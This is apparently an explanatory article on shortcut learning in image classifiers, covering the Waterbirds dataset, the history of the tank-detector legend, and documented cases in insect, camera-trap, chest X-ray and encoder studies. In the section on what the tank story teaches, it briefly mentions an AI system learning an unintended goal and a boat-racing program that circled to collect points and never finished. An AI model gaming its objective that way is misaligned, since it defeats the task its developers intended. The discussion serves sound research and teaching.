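# Spurious correlations in image classifiers, and whether networks need commonsense to generalise

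## How an image classifier can score well on the wrong cue

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, programs that learn a rule from labelled examples instead of getting it from a programmer. That rule can use any feature that separates the examples by label, even one that isn't part of the labelled object. If nearly all the cows in a collection stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a network can sort the pictures by the colour of the ground. It will then do well on similar pictures but mislabel a cow in the desert.

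The most famous case, an army tank detector that learned to recognise something other than tanks, is probably a legend. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, popularised it while arguing that a network must share human commonsense to generalise as people do.

### Training and testing

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. Over many layers, it multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results to produce a score for each label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, of which there are millions.

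For each training picture x with its label y, a formula known as the loss gives a number that is small when the right label gets a high score and large when it does not. Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n training pictures as low as possible:

(1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The training program computes the loss on a batch of pictures, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. Minimising the average loss in this way is called empirical risk minimisation, and every picture counts equally in the average. The loss formula uses only the picture and its label, so no term in it favours a cow's head over the grass under its feet.

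A low loss on the training pictures is little evidence that a network can label new ones, because a large network can fit each training picture individually. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, in which they set aside a random part of the collection before training and afterwards count how many of those pictures the network labels correctly. Because the split is random, both parts contain pictures from the same source in roughly the same proportions (statisticians say "independent and identically distributed"). The score is therefore a fair estimate of the network's accuracy on further pictures from that source, but not on pictures from elsewhere.

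### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset that makes this failure easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to answer "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, and "landbird" for the rest. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the other background.

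In this example, the bird's own features, such as its bill or webbed feet, are the target cue. A target cue, which papers often call a "core feature", is a feature of the thing the label names. The background is an accidental cue, a feature that appears with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label names. The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but not everywhere the classifier will be used. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an accidental cue, does well on ordinary tests, and fails when the cue no longer appears with the label.

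Sagawa and colleagues report a training set of 4,795 pictures, with only 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024), which describes a method for finding such groups automatically, gives the full breakdown by group.

| Group | Training pictures | Share of training set | Test pictures | Answer from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | wrong |
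| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | right |

A classifier could take a simple shortcut by ignoring the bird and answering "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. On the training set, this rule is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%, but it is wrong for all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land.

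A held-out test with the same proportions as the training data cannot reveal that a classifier relies on the background. Out of 1,000 such pictures, about 730 would show landbirds on land and 220 waterbirds on water, so a classifier that uses only the background would get about 950 right. A classifier that uses only the bird and misidentifies one in twenty, whatever the background, would also get about 950 right. A larger test would not distinguish the two, since it would only measure the same 95% accuracy more precisely.

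Changing the proportions does help. An outside, or "out-of-distribution", test uses pictures gathered or altered differently, so the accidental cue may no longer help. The Waterbirds test set is one, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The background rule gets 2,897 of its 5,794 pictures right, exactly half, which is no better than chance. Another measure, worst-group accuracy, is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and background. It is 0% for the background rule and 95% for its rival. To calculate it, somebody must have recorded the background of every test picture, and so must already have suspected that the background mattered.

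Real networks also tend to follow the background, though less strictly than the background rule does. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on the Waterbirds pictures. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set, so 97.3% is about what an ordinary held-out test would have shown. The average is high because the rare groups have so little weight. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points.

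When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the pictures, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, close to the result of classifying by background alone. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 74.9% worst-group accuracy for the same type of network with standard training, so the figure depends heavily on training length and settings. Methods designed to raise worst-group accuracy can increase it further.

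*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a more direct check, in which researchers blanked out the regions that a trained Waterbirds classifier of a different design had treated as foreground in 1,000 test pictures. The classifier's accuracy was still 90.6% and 97.3% on the two groups where bird and background match, and 30.3% and 34.5% on the two where they do not. A classifier that used only the background would score 100% on the matching groups and 0% on the others. Some of the difference may come from parts of the bird that stayed visible, since the masks came from the classifier and not from hand-drawn outlines.

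### Other names for the same trouble

The literature has several terms for this. "Dataset bias" refers to a fault in the collection of images. "Confounder" comes from statistics, where it means a third factor that influences two things that vary together. "Clever Hans" comes from animal psychology, and refers to a horse that appeared to understand people's questions. Examination showed that he was responding to small changes in the questioner's face, and he could not answer when he could not see it.

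Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, treat the terms in their title as names for one basic problem and distinguish two sources of it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, where waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do. Other correlations come from how people collect the pictures, as would happen if a photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the others.

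The word "spurious" has several meanings. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but such a correlation can still be safe to use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight: the tide's range and the night's brightness both follow the phase of the moon, so one could predict either from the other indefinitely. They surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a person would not have used it, or because relying on it would harm someone. Of these criteria, failure on new data is the one an outside test can measure. Whether a person would have used the correlation is closer to what the Dreyfuses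 had in mind.

### Three failures that people confuse

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the most widely used framing of the subject. It starts with all the decision rules a network could follow. Only some of them label the training images correctly, fewer also pass a held-out test, and fewer still, including the intended rule, pass tests on images from a different distribution. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on images from a different distribution.

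Under this scheme, memorising is a different fault from taking a shortcut. If a network has only memorised the labels of its training pictures, it fails on new pictures from the same collection, so the held-out test reveals the fault. A network that relies on the background passes that test easily because it has learned a pattern that holds across the collection, though not the one anyone wanted it to learn.

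A network can rely on an accidental cue and also memorise training pictures, which is probably why people confuse the two. The fully trained ResNet50 labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but scored only 60.0% on its worst group in the test. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attribute this pattern to a large network using the accidental cue for most pictures and memorising the exceptions. But a network can also use the cue without memorising anything. After one pass through the pictures, ResNet50 scored 7.1% on its worst group in training and 6.7% in the test, so it was getting the exceptions wrong in both rather than memorising them.

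A classifier can also mislabel new kinds of object without relying on an accidental cue. The Waterbirds list of seabirds does not include penguins, and a classifier that judged only by the bird might still label a penguin a landbird because nothing in training had that shape. It would also have to label a bicycle "landbird" or "waterbird", because those are the only labels it has.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a classifier fails because it learned a shortcut or because the object is new to it. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern, nothing like a photograph, that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. Although the pattern is a new kind of object, the researchers read the result as evidence about the rule the networks had learned for real guitars, which may respond to strings or a curved outline rather than the whole instrument. A clean test for a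 shortcut keeps the objects familiar and changes only the accidental cue. In the Waterbirds test, for example, the birds come from the same collection as the training birds, and only the frequency of each background changes.

### Several rules, one set of examples

Training examples can fit several rules without showing which one is intended, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned the positions. It could have sorted its training examples by at least three cues: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.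 This makes it harder to say that the network learned the wrong rule, or that better training would have found the right one. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper published in The Gradient, concludes that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. A convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, would have avoided this particular shortcut because of its design, even with the same examples.

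Waterbirds contains 240 pictures that contradict the background rule. Roder and Schweighofer also trained a network on a version without them, where bird and background fit the labels equally well. On test pictures that included the missing combinations, the network got 68.4% overall and 33.4% on its worst group, so it had learned some mixture of the two cues. There are always more than two rules a network could learn, because infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, as Bell and Wang point out.

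The training images also don't show which cue is accidental, because they fit several rules. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task had been to name the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one, for the same images. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people usually have firm expectations about it.

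## The story of the tank detector and its origin

The earliest known printed version of the tank story appears to be in Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, an article on the prospects of neural networks. The story is set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. The army wanted a network that could recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. The network succeeded, and it also correctly sorted pictures they had held back from each set. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Someone eventually noticed that the training pictures without tanks had been taken in cloudy weather and those with tanks in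 sunny weather, so the network had learned to distinguish a wood with shadows from one without.

The network had passed a held-out test but failed an outside test, as classifiers that rely on a shortcut do. The Dreyfuses used the story to support their argument about commonsense, and introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the attempt to model intelligence with neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus printed the story again that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words but without "the legend of". In *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about his search for the source, Jeff Kaufman (2015) noted that the book omits these words and that neither text cites a source.

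### How the versions disagree

The essayist Gwern Branwen published the fullest investigation, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, on his website in 2011 and has added to it since. He collected about two dozen versions of the story. The table compares six of them, which come from the Dreyfuses' article, a 1994 tutorial for chemists by Royston Goodacre and colleagues, a web page by Neil Fraser (1998), a statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg (2007), a filmed interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2011) and a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby (2012).

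| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny (tanks) from cloudy | The researchers took more pictures |
| Goodacre and colleagues | Forest scenes with and without tanks | Sunny (tanks) from overcast | It failed on a new set of pictures |
| Fraser | Trees with and without tanks, 100 pictures of each | Cloudy (tanks) from sunny | The Pentagon commissioned new pictures |
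| Rugg | NATO tanks and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona from grey winter steppe | A demonstration for the military went wrong |
| Minsky | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darker film from lighter film | Within hours, someone saw that the two rolls had been through different processing |
| Whitby | An army range with and without tanks | Morning shadows (tanks) from afternoon shadows | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

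Other versions of the story vary even more. In one, the network separates real tanks from plywood ones. In a version told in a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the story takes place during the Gulf War and the network is inside unmanned tanks, which didn't fire on bright days and fired at everything on hazy ones. One man recalled hearing the story in 1984, with pigeons in place of the network. If he remembered correctly, it was circulating at least eight years before the Dreyfuses' article, which would fit their calling it a legend.

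Some retellings also differ in how the network failed. In a 2003 technical report, David Gerhard described a network that did very well in training but failed on new data, with no successful held-out test in between. Memorising the training data would be enough to cause this, so his version doesn't need sunshine as an explanation.

Branwen puts more weight on the citations than on the contradictions, since people garble true stories too. The citations lead back to a recent retelling, often the Dreyfuses', and stop there, whereas those for a garbled true story usually lead to a document. He gives the example of the tale that the founders of AI expected one student to solve computer vision in a summer. It goes back to a real proposal of 1955, which said only that ten people might make a significant advance in two months. Nobody has produced such a document for the tank story. As early as 1994,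 Fernando Pereira retold it on an internet forum about computer risks and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened or was only "urban folklore".

Kaufman gave other reasons to doubt the story. It flatters listeners by letting them feel cleverer than the experts, and none of the many people who would have worked on such a project had come forward to correct it. He had also found it suspicious that people were already calling the story a legend in 1992, because he assumed that the events could be only five to ten years old by then. He withdrew that assumption in 2017, after a reader sent him a paper from 1964. The earlier date also weakens his point about the participants' silence, since fewer of them would have been alive or paying attention when the story became famous.

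### Two anecdotes from the 1960s

In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall of the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania described a two-level program for finding complex targets in aerial photographs. The first level made many small decisions about local areas of the picture, and the second combined them.

Kanal recalled the work in 1991, in a foreword that Branwen quotes. Each unit in the system added up weighted inputs and output yes or no depending on whether the total passed a threshold, much as in a perceptron, but the Philco group calculated the weights statistically instead of adjusting them example by example. Kanal wrote that the method worked so well on a project to recognise tanks that the Army agency paying for it made the final reports secret. The agency then moved the promised funding to a rival group that worked with optical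 filters. Kanal mentioned no failure, and according to Branwen the 1964 paper does not either. Kanal's account may be favourable because he was recalling his own project thirty years later.

There is also a technical reason to doubt that this system could have gone wrong by measuring brightness. Before classifying a picture, the Philco group put it through an operation called the Laplacian, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a measure of how much it differs from its surroundings. In the simplest digital form, the new value is

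(sum of the four neighbouring pixels) − 4 × (the pixel itself)

For a pixel of brightness 50 whose four neighbours are all at 80, the result is (4 × 80) − (4 × 50) = 120. If the whole picture becomes brighter by 40, the result is still (4 × 120) − (4 × 90) = 120. A patch of even brightness gives zero whether it is light or dark. Mostly edges remain, and the program then reduced these to black and white. An earlier Philco report, which Branwen also quotes, noted that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

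That rules out the versions in which the network measured the total amount of light, as long as the light changed by the same amount everywhere. But stronger sunlight also increases contrast, which the Laplacian alone would not cancel. The Laplacian would also leave the edges of shadows, which are what the network had learned to detect in the Dreyfuses' version. Against that version, Branwen argues that the Philco photographs seem to have been taken under similar and perhaps controlled lighting. He admits that he finds the paper's account of the processing hard to follow.

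The other anecdote comes from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In February 2013 he emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and had often used the tank story, to say that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he wrote, he had heard a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles describe how a "random net" could be trained to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin remarked from the audience that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and he suggested that the net had learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not mention in the email whether anyone checked this explanation.

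### How a question could become a fact

Branwen connects the two anecdotes by supposing that Fredkin heard a talk on the Philco work between about 1960 and 1963 and asked a question that nobody in the room could settle. In his account, listeners repeated the question as a shrewd criticism and came to describe the possible flaw as an actual one. Army secrecy would have kept the Philco group from publishing anything to contradict the rumour. Later tellers had to explain what caused the difference in brightness and how the researchers discovered it, so they added details about the weather, the film processing and the ruined demonstration. Eventually a version reached Hubert Dreyfus, who published it.

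Documents support only the start of this chain, through the 1964 paper and Kanal's recollection of success with tanks, and its end, through the printed versions from 1992 onwards. Fredkin's email is good evidence that he remembered making such a remark, though he wrote it half a century later, when the story was already famous. But he named neither the speaker nor the company, and his description does not match the Philco work very closely. He remembered pictures of a field and a "random net" that learned by training, whereas Kanal and Randall used aerial photographs and weights calculated by statistics. Branwen's account of how the story spread is plausible, but his choice of the Philco talk as its starting point is a guess.

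The story could have started somewhere other than Philco. Branwen doubts that it came from another military project, partly because tanks seem not to have been a major subject of early neural-network research and partly because reports from such a project should be public by now. However, the US government did release one such report in 2005, with the contractor's name removed. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes an adaptive program that adjusted its weights until it made no errors on its training pictures. On tank and background pictures it had not seen, the program got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, or 84.3% overall. About five in six of the test pictures therefore showed tanks, so always answering "tank" would have scored about 83%.

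The contractor had planned to use a learning machine called Conflex I, but it broke down. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* shows that the agency was considering such machines for reading photographs while the Air Force and the Navy were funding the research. Several groups could therefore have given the talk that Fredkin remembered, but this does not show that the story is true. The 1966 report attributes some of the program's errors to training it for too long, perhaps on poor examples, and does not mention brightness. Nobody appears to have published a report at the time of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

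In his interview, Minsky also described a better-attested case. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell scores of Bach chorales from scores by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one lower corner of the page had a single whole note in one set and four quarter notes in the other, so the perceptron could have sorted the scores by that corner alone. The friend checked his data and confirmed that it had. This too is a recollection from decades later, but Minsky knew the researcher and found the cue himself. When he then told the tank story, he could place it only at "one of our research institutions".

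### What people have used the story to teach

Goodacre and colleagues told chemists the story as a warning to choose training examples carefully. Fraser used it to show that nobody can tell how a large network reaches its answers. In *God, Science and Mind* (2012), Dennis Polis took it as evidence that training a network is mindless and so cannot explain awareness.

Yudkowsky's 2008 version is the most carefully reasoned. The researchers have 200 photographs and train the network on half of them. It classifies the other half correctly, which rules out memorising, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. Yudkowsky also applied the story to the goals of advanced AI. If builders teach a system its goals through examples, it may learn a different goal that happened to fit them all, and tests on more examples of the same kind would not reveal this. He said that he had never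 found an original source and that the parable "might or might not be fact".

Branwen thinks that people should stop telling the tank story. In his view, fiction already has too much influence on how people discuss AI, and a legend can't show how common or serious the problem is. Researchers who build tools to detect shortcuts need real failures to test them on. He also fears that the story makes people complacent, because it portrays networks as toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways. He considers the problem overrated, since he expects training on large and varied datasets to remove most shortcuts. He worries more about systems that successfully pursue a badly chosen goal. In a boat-racing game, for example, one program circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race, and more representative data would not have helped.

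Fraser had already given the usual reply in 1998, that the story might be apocryphal but this doesn't matter because it illustrates the problem perfectly. This answers part of Branwen's case well. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a network could pass a held-out test for the wrong reason, and an invented example can establish that as well as a real one. An invented example cannot show that such failures are frequent or that they survive ordinary checks, which many people who tell the story also want it to show. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose insect classifier had learned to rely on bubbles in the preserving alcohol, said he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His case shows that the danger is real and that knowing the story did not protect him from it.

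Keeping the story but labelling it a legend has not reliably stopped people from presenting it as fact. Hubert Dreyfus included the label in an article but left it out of a book published the same year. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, lists the tank detector as an incident and attaches Branwen's debunking as a report on it.

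## Accidental cues found in real classifiers

Several real classifiers, including Dietterich's insect classifier, learned accidental cues, as the tank detector is supposed to have done. The evidence ranges from one researcher's recollection to experiments that changed a single cue and measured the result. In most cases the cue came from how somebody gathered the pictures: the order they worked in, the place, the hospital or the camera.

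### Collection routine

Dietterich's group built a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insect. The specimens were stored in boxes sorted by class, so student workers photographed them in alcohol one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, which gave each class its own bubble pattern. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected its answer, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

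Dietterich's account, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, gives no accuracy figures. He concluded that one should "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the vials in random order, there would have been just as many bubbles, but they would no longer have correlated with the class, even if nobody had thought of bubbles beforehand.

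Randomising works only when the collector controls the order of events. In 2017 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran one to identify the kinds of fish in photographs from fishing boats. One entrant, Gidi Shperber, used a standard network already trained on other photographs. It solved the problem almost at once, but then failed on the contest's own validation pictures. The boat was a cue to the kind of fish, and the validation pictures presumably came from other boats. A contest organiser can't assign fish to boats at random, but can reserve all the pictures from some boats for testing, rather than a random selection of pictures.

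### Place

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested classifiers on photographs from locations held out of training. The photographs came from camera traps, which biologists install in the wild to take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, and the mix of species differs from camera to camera, so a network that recognises the location can often guess the animal.

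Their dataset has 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal, taken by 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten of the cameras, all taken on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same cameras, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. All the cameras were in one region with the same species, so new kinds of animal could not explain a failure. The table gives the error rate with empty pictures removed. A camera takes up to five pictures in a burst, and the rows marked "burst" count a burst as correct if the network classified any of its pictures correctly.

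| What the network saw | Errors at familiar cameras | Errors at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, burst | 14.9% | 28.7% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Crop around the animal, burst | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Cropping out most of the scenery halved the errors at new cameras, but a network given only the crops still made more than twice as many errors there as at familiar cameras. The scenery is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A crop still contains some vegetation, and the lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also change from place to place. Beery and colleagues found a similar overall mix of species in the two groups of cameras, so they doubt that the mix caused the gap. Their experiment measures how much errors increase at new places, but not how much each cue contributes to the increase.

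Even pictures from familiar cameras became harder to classify when the researchers split the training and test sets at a single date instead of by alternating days, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. An ordinary random split would have hidden this too, since it puts pictures from every season in both sets.

The same researchers gave three pictures of cows to a commercial labelling service. It labelled the cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For the two pictures of cows on a beach, "cow" was not among its top five labels, and the closest label was "mammal", which appeared for only one of them. Three pictures from 2018 are weak evidence about labelling services in general, but they show that the failure with cows does happen in practice.

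Accuracy can fall further when a classifier is used in a different region. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that it sometimes falls "catastrophically" there, as unfamiliar species add to the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *WildIng* (2026) describes a model meant to recognise animals across regions and evaluates it on the 2018 pictures and others from the African savanna.

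### Hospitals

Hospitals differ in both their patients and their X-ray machines. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when a network learns from both differences at once. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these X-rays also counted one as positive when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

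The researchers measured success by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen film with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The higher figure overstated its performance within each hospital, which was 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. The network did better on the mixture because recognising the hospital helps there. About 91% of the pneumonia films in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the films without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without examining the lungs, gives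 an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The network used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but it didn't depend on the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

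Another experiment changed only the link between hospital and disease. It used five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC on films from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
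| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the ordinary held-out test when the link between hospital and disease was stronger, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. A stronger link may even have made the network worse there, but this is less certain because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia. The AUC of 0.641, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.552 to 0.730.

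A network trained for use in a single hospital can still learn accidental cues. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a cue for the disease. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the films by hand.

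Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from X-rays in which all the positive films came from one source and all the negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive films, mostly from figures in scientific papers and other web pages, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on films from Spain. The researchers then trained a second detector on the Spanish films, where positives and negatives came from the same region. It also did well on held-out films from its own dataset and poorly on outside films.

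DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the left-right markers were a cue by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. They also considered whether the labels might mean different things in the two datasets, since a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. Counting only the Spanish films in which a radiologist had noted such signs did not close the gap.

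DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on an outside dataset can miss a shortcut if the cue works in both datasets. For instance, networks could identify a patient's sex in either dataset, so if the disease were more common in the same sex in both, a detector could use sex to improve its predictions without finding anything in the lungs. Because of this, and because half the performance was lost in the outside test, they conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their measurements, because they did not determine how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that work in both datasets.

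Later work suggests that accidental cues depend a good deal on how people assemble a dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) introduced networks that each check a dataset for one kind of cue. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the cue is correlated with the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other cues.

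Accidental cues are still a problem in medical imaging. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a tool that checks X-ray collections before training. According to the paper, shortcuts from patient positioning and text annotations are a major reason so few early COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. The paper adds that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help.

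### The camera

In Minsky's version of the tank story, somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently. Digital photographs also carry traces of how they were made. The lens, the sensor, and the software that sharpens, resizes and compresses the picture all affect its fine detail, usually in ways people can't see.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for accidental cues in 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use to classify pictures or search for similar ones. Without changing the encoders, they trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers how a picture had been processed. One task was to identify which of six levels of JPEG compression, the usual method of shrinking picture files, had been applied. Guessing would be right 17% of the time,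 but the classifier was right more than 80% of the time with numbers from the best vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text.

Identifying the camera's manufacturer is a harder test to set up, because people photograph different things with different cameras. The researchers covered 95% of each picture to hide the subject, leaving only the edges visible, and used different photographers for training and testing. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% with every vision-language model, and above 30% with some.

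An encoder could carry such information without harm, so Ramos and colleagues tested whether it interfered with recognising the subject. They labelled each test picture by finding the training pictures whose numbers were closest to its own. Accuracy fell markedly in the sensitive encoders when training pictures of the right class had a different compression level from the test picture and those of all the wrong classes had the same level. Accuracy hardly changed when all the training pictures shared one level and only the test picture differed. Compression therefore caused errors mainly when it went with the wrong label, just as a background does.

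The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection of pictures. All of the encoders did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85%, so it must sometimes have ranked a picture of a different subject from the same type of camera above the matching picture from the other type.

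Ramos and colleagues could not say why encoders were so sensitive, because retraining them is expensive and companies often keep their training data private. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, largely the same group, argue that cameras and file settings correlate with subjects in the training data, so networks learn them as shortcuts. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

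To measure how strongly settings and subjects go together, they used a statistic called Cramér's V. It starts from a table that counts how many pictures of each class have each setting. For each cell, one works out the count to expect if class and setting were unrelated, and then adds up the departures from it:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of pictures and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when class and setting are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely related as possible. For example, if two classes of 100 pictures each split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55 between two settings, every expected count is 50. Then χ² is 4 × 25/50 = 2, and V is √(2/200) = 0.1.

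For JPEG settings, Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard research collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000. They acknowledge that both values are low and hard to interpret, and rely only on the comparison. Chance could affect the comparison too, because it pushes V above zero when many classes contain few pictures each, which is more of a problem in ImageNet-21k. Four types of network were all more sensitive to camera and file settings after training on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k. The collections also differ in size and content, so this is weak evidence about what caused the difference. Still, the results are evidence against Branwen's expectation that large, varied collections will remove most shortcuts, since the larger collection appears to have the stronger link.

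A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k. They then recompressed every training picture, using the setting of its class with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V rose almost exactly in proportion to p, to about 0.1 at p = 10% and about 0.8 at p = 80%. About 45 classes shared each setting, so a network that used only the setting could have been right on only 2.2% of the pictures, and the setting was useful mainly for narrowing down the possible classes.

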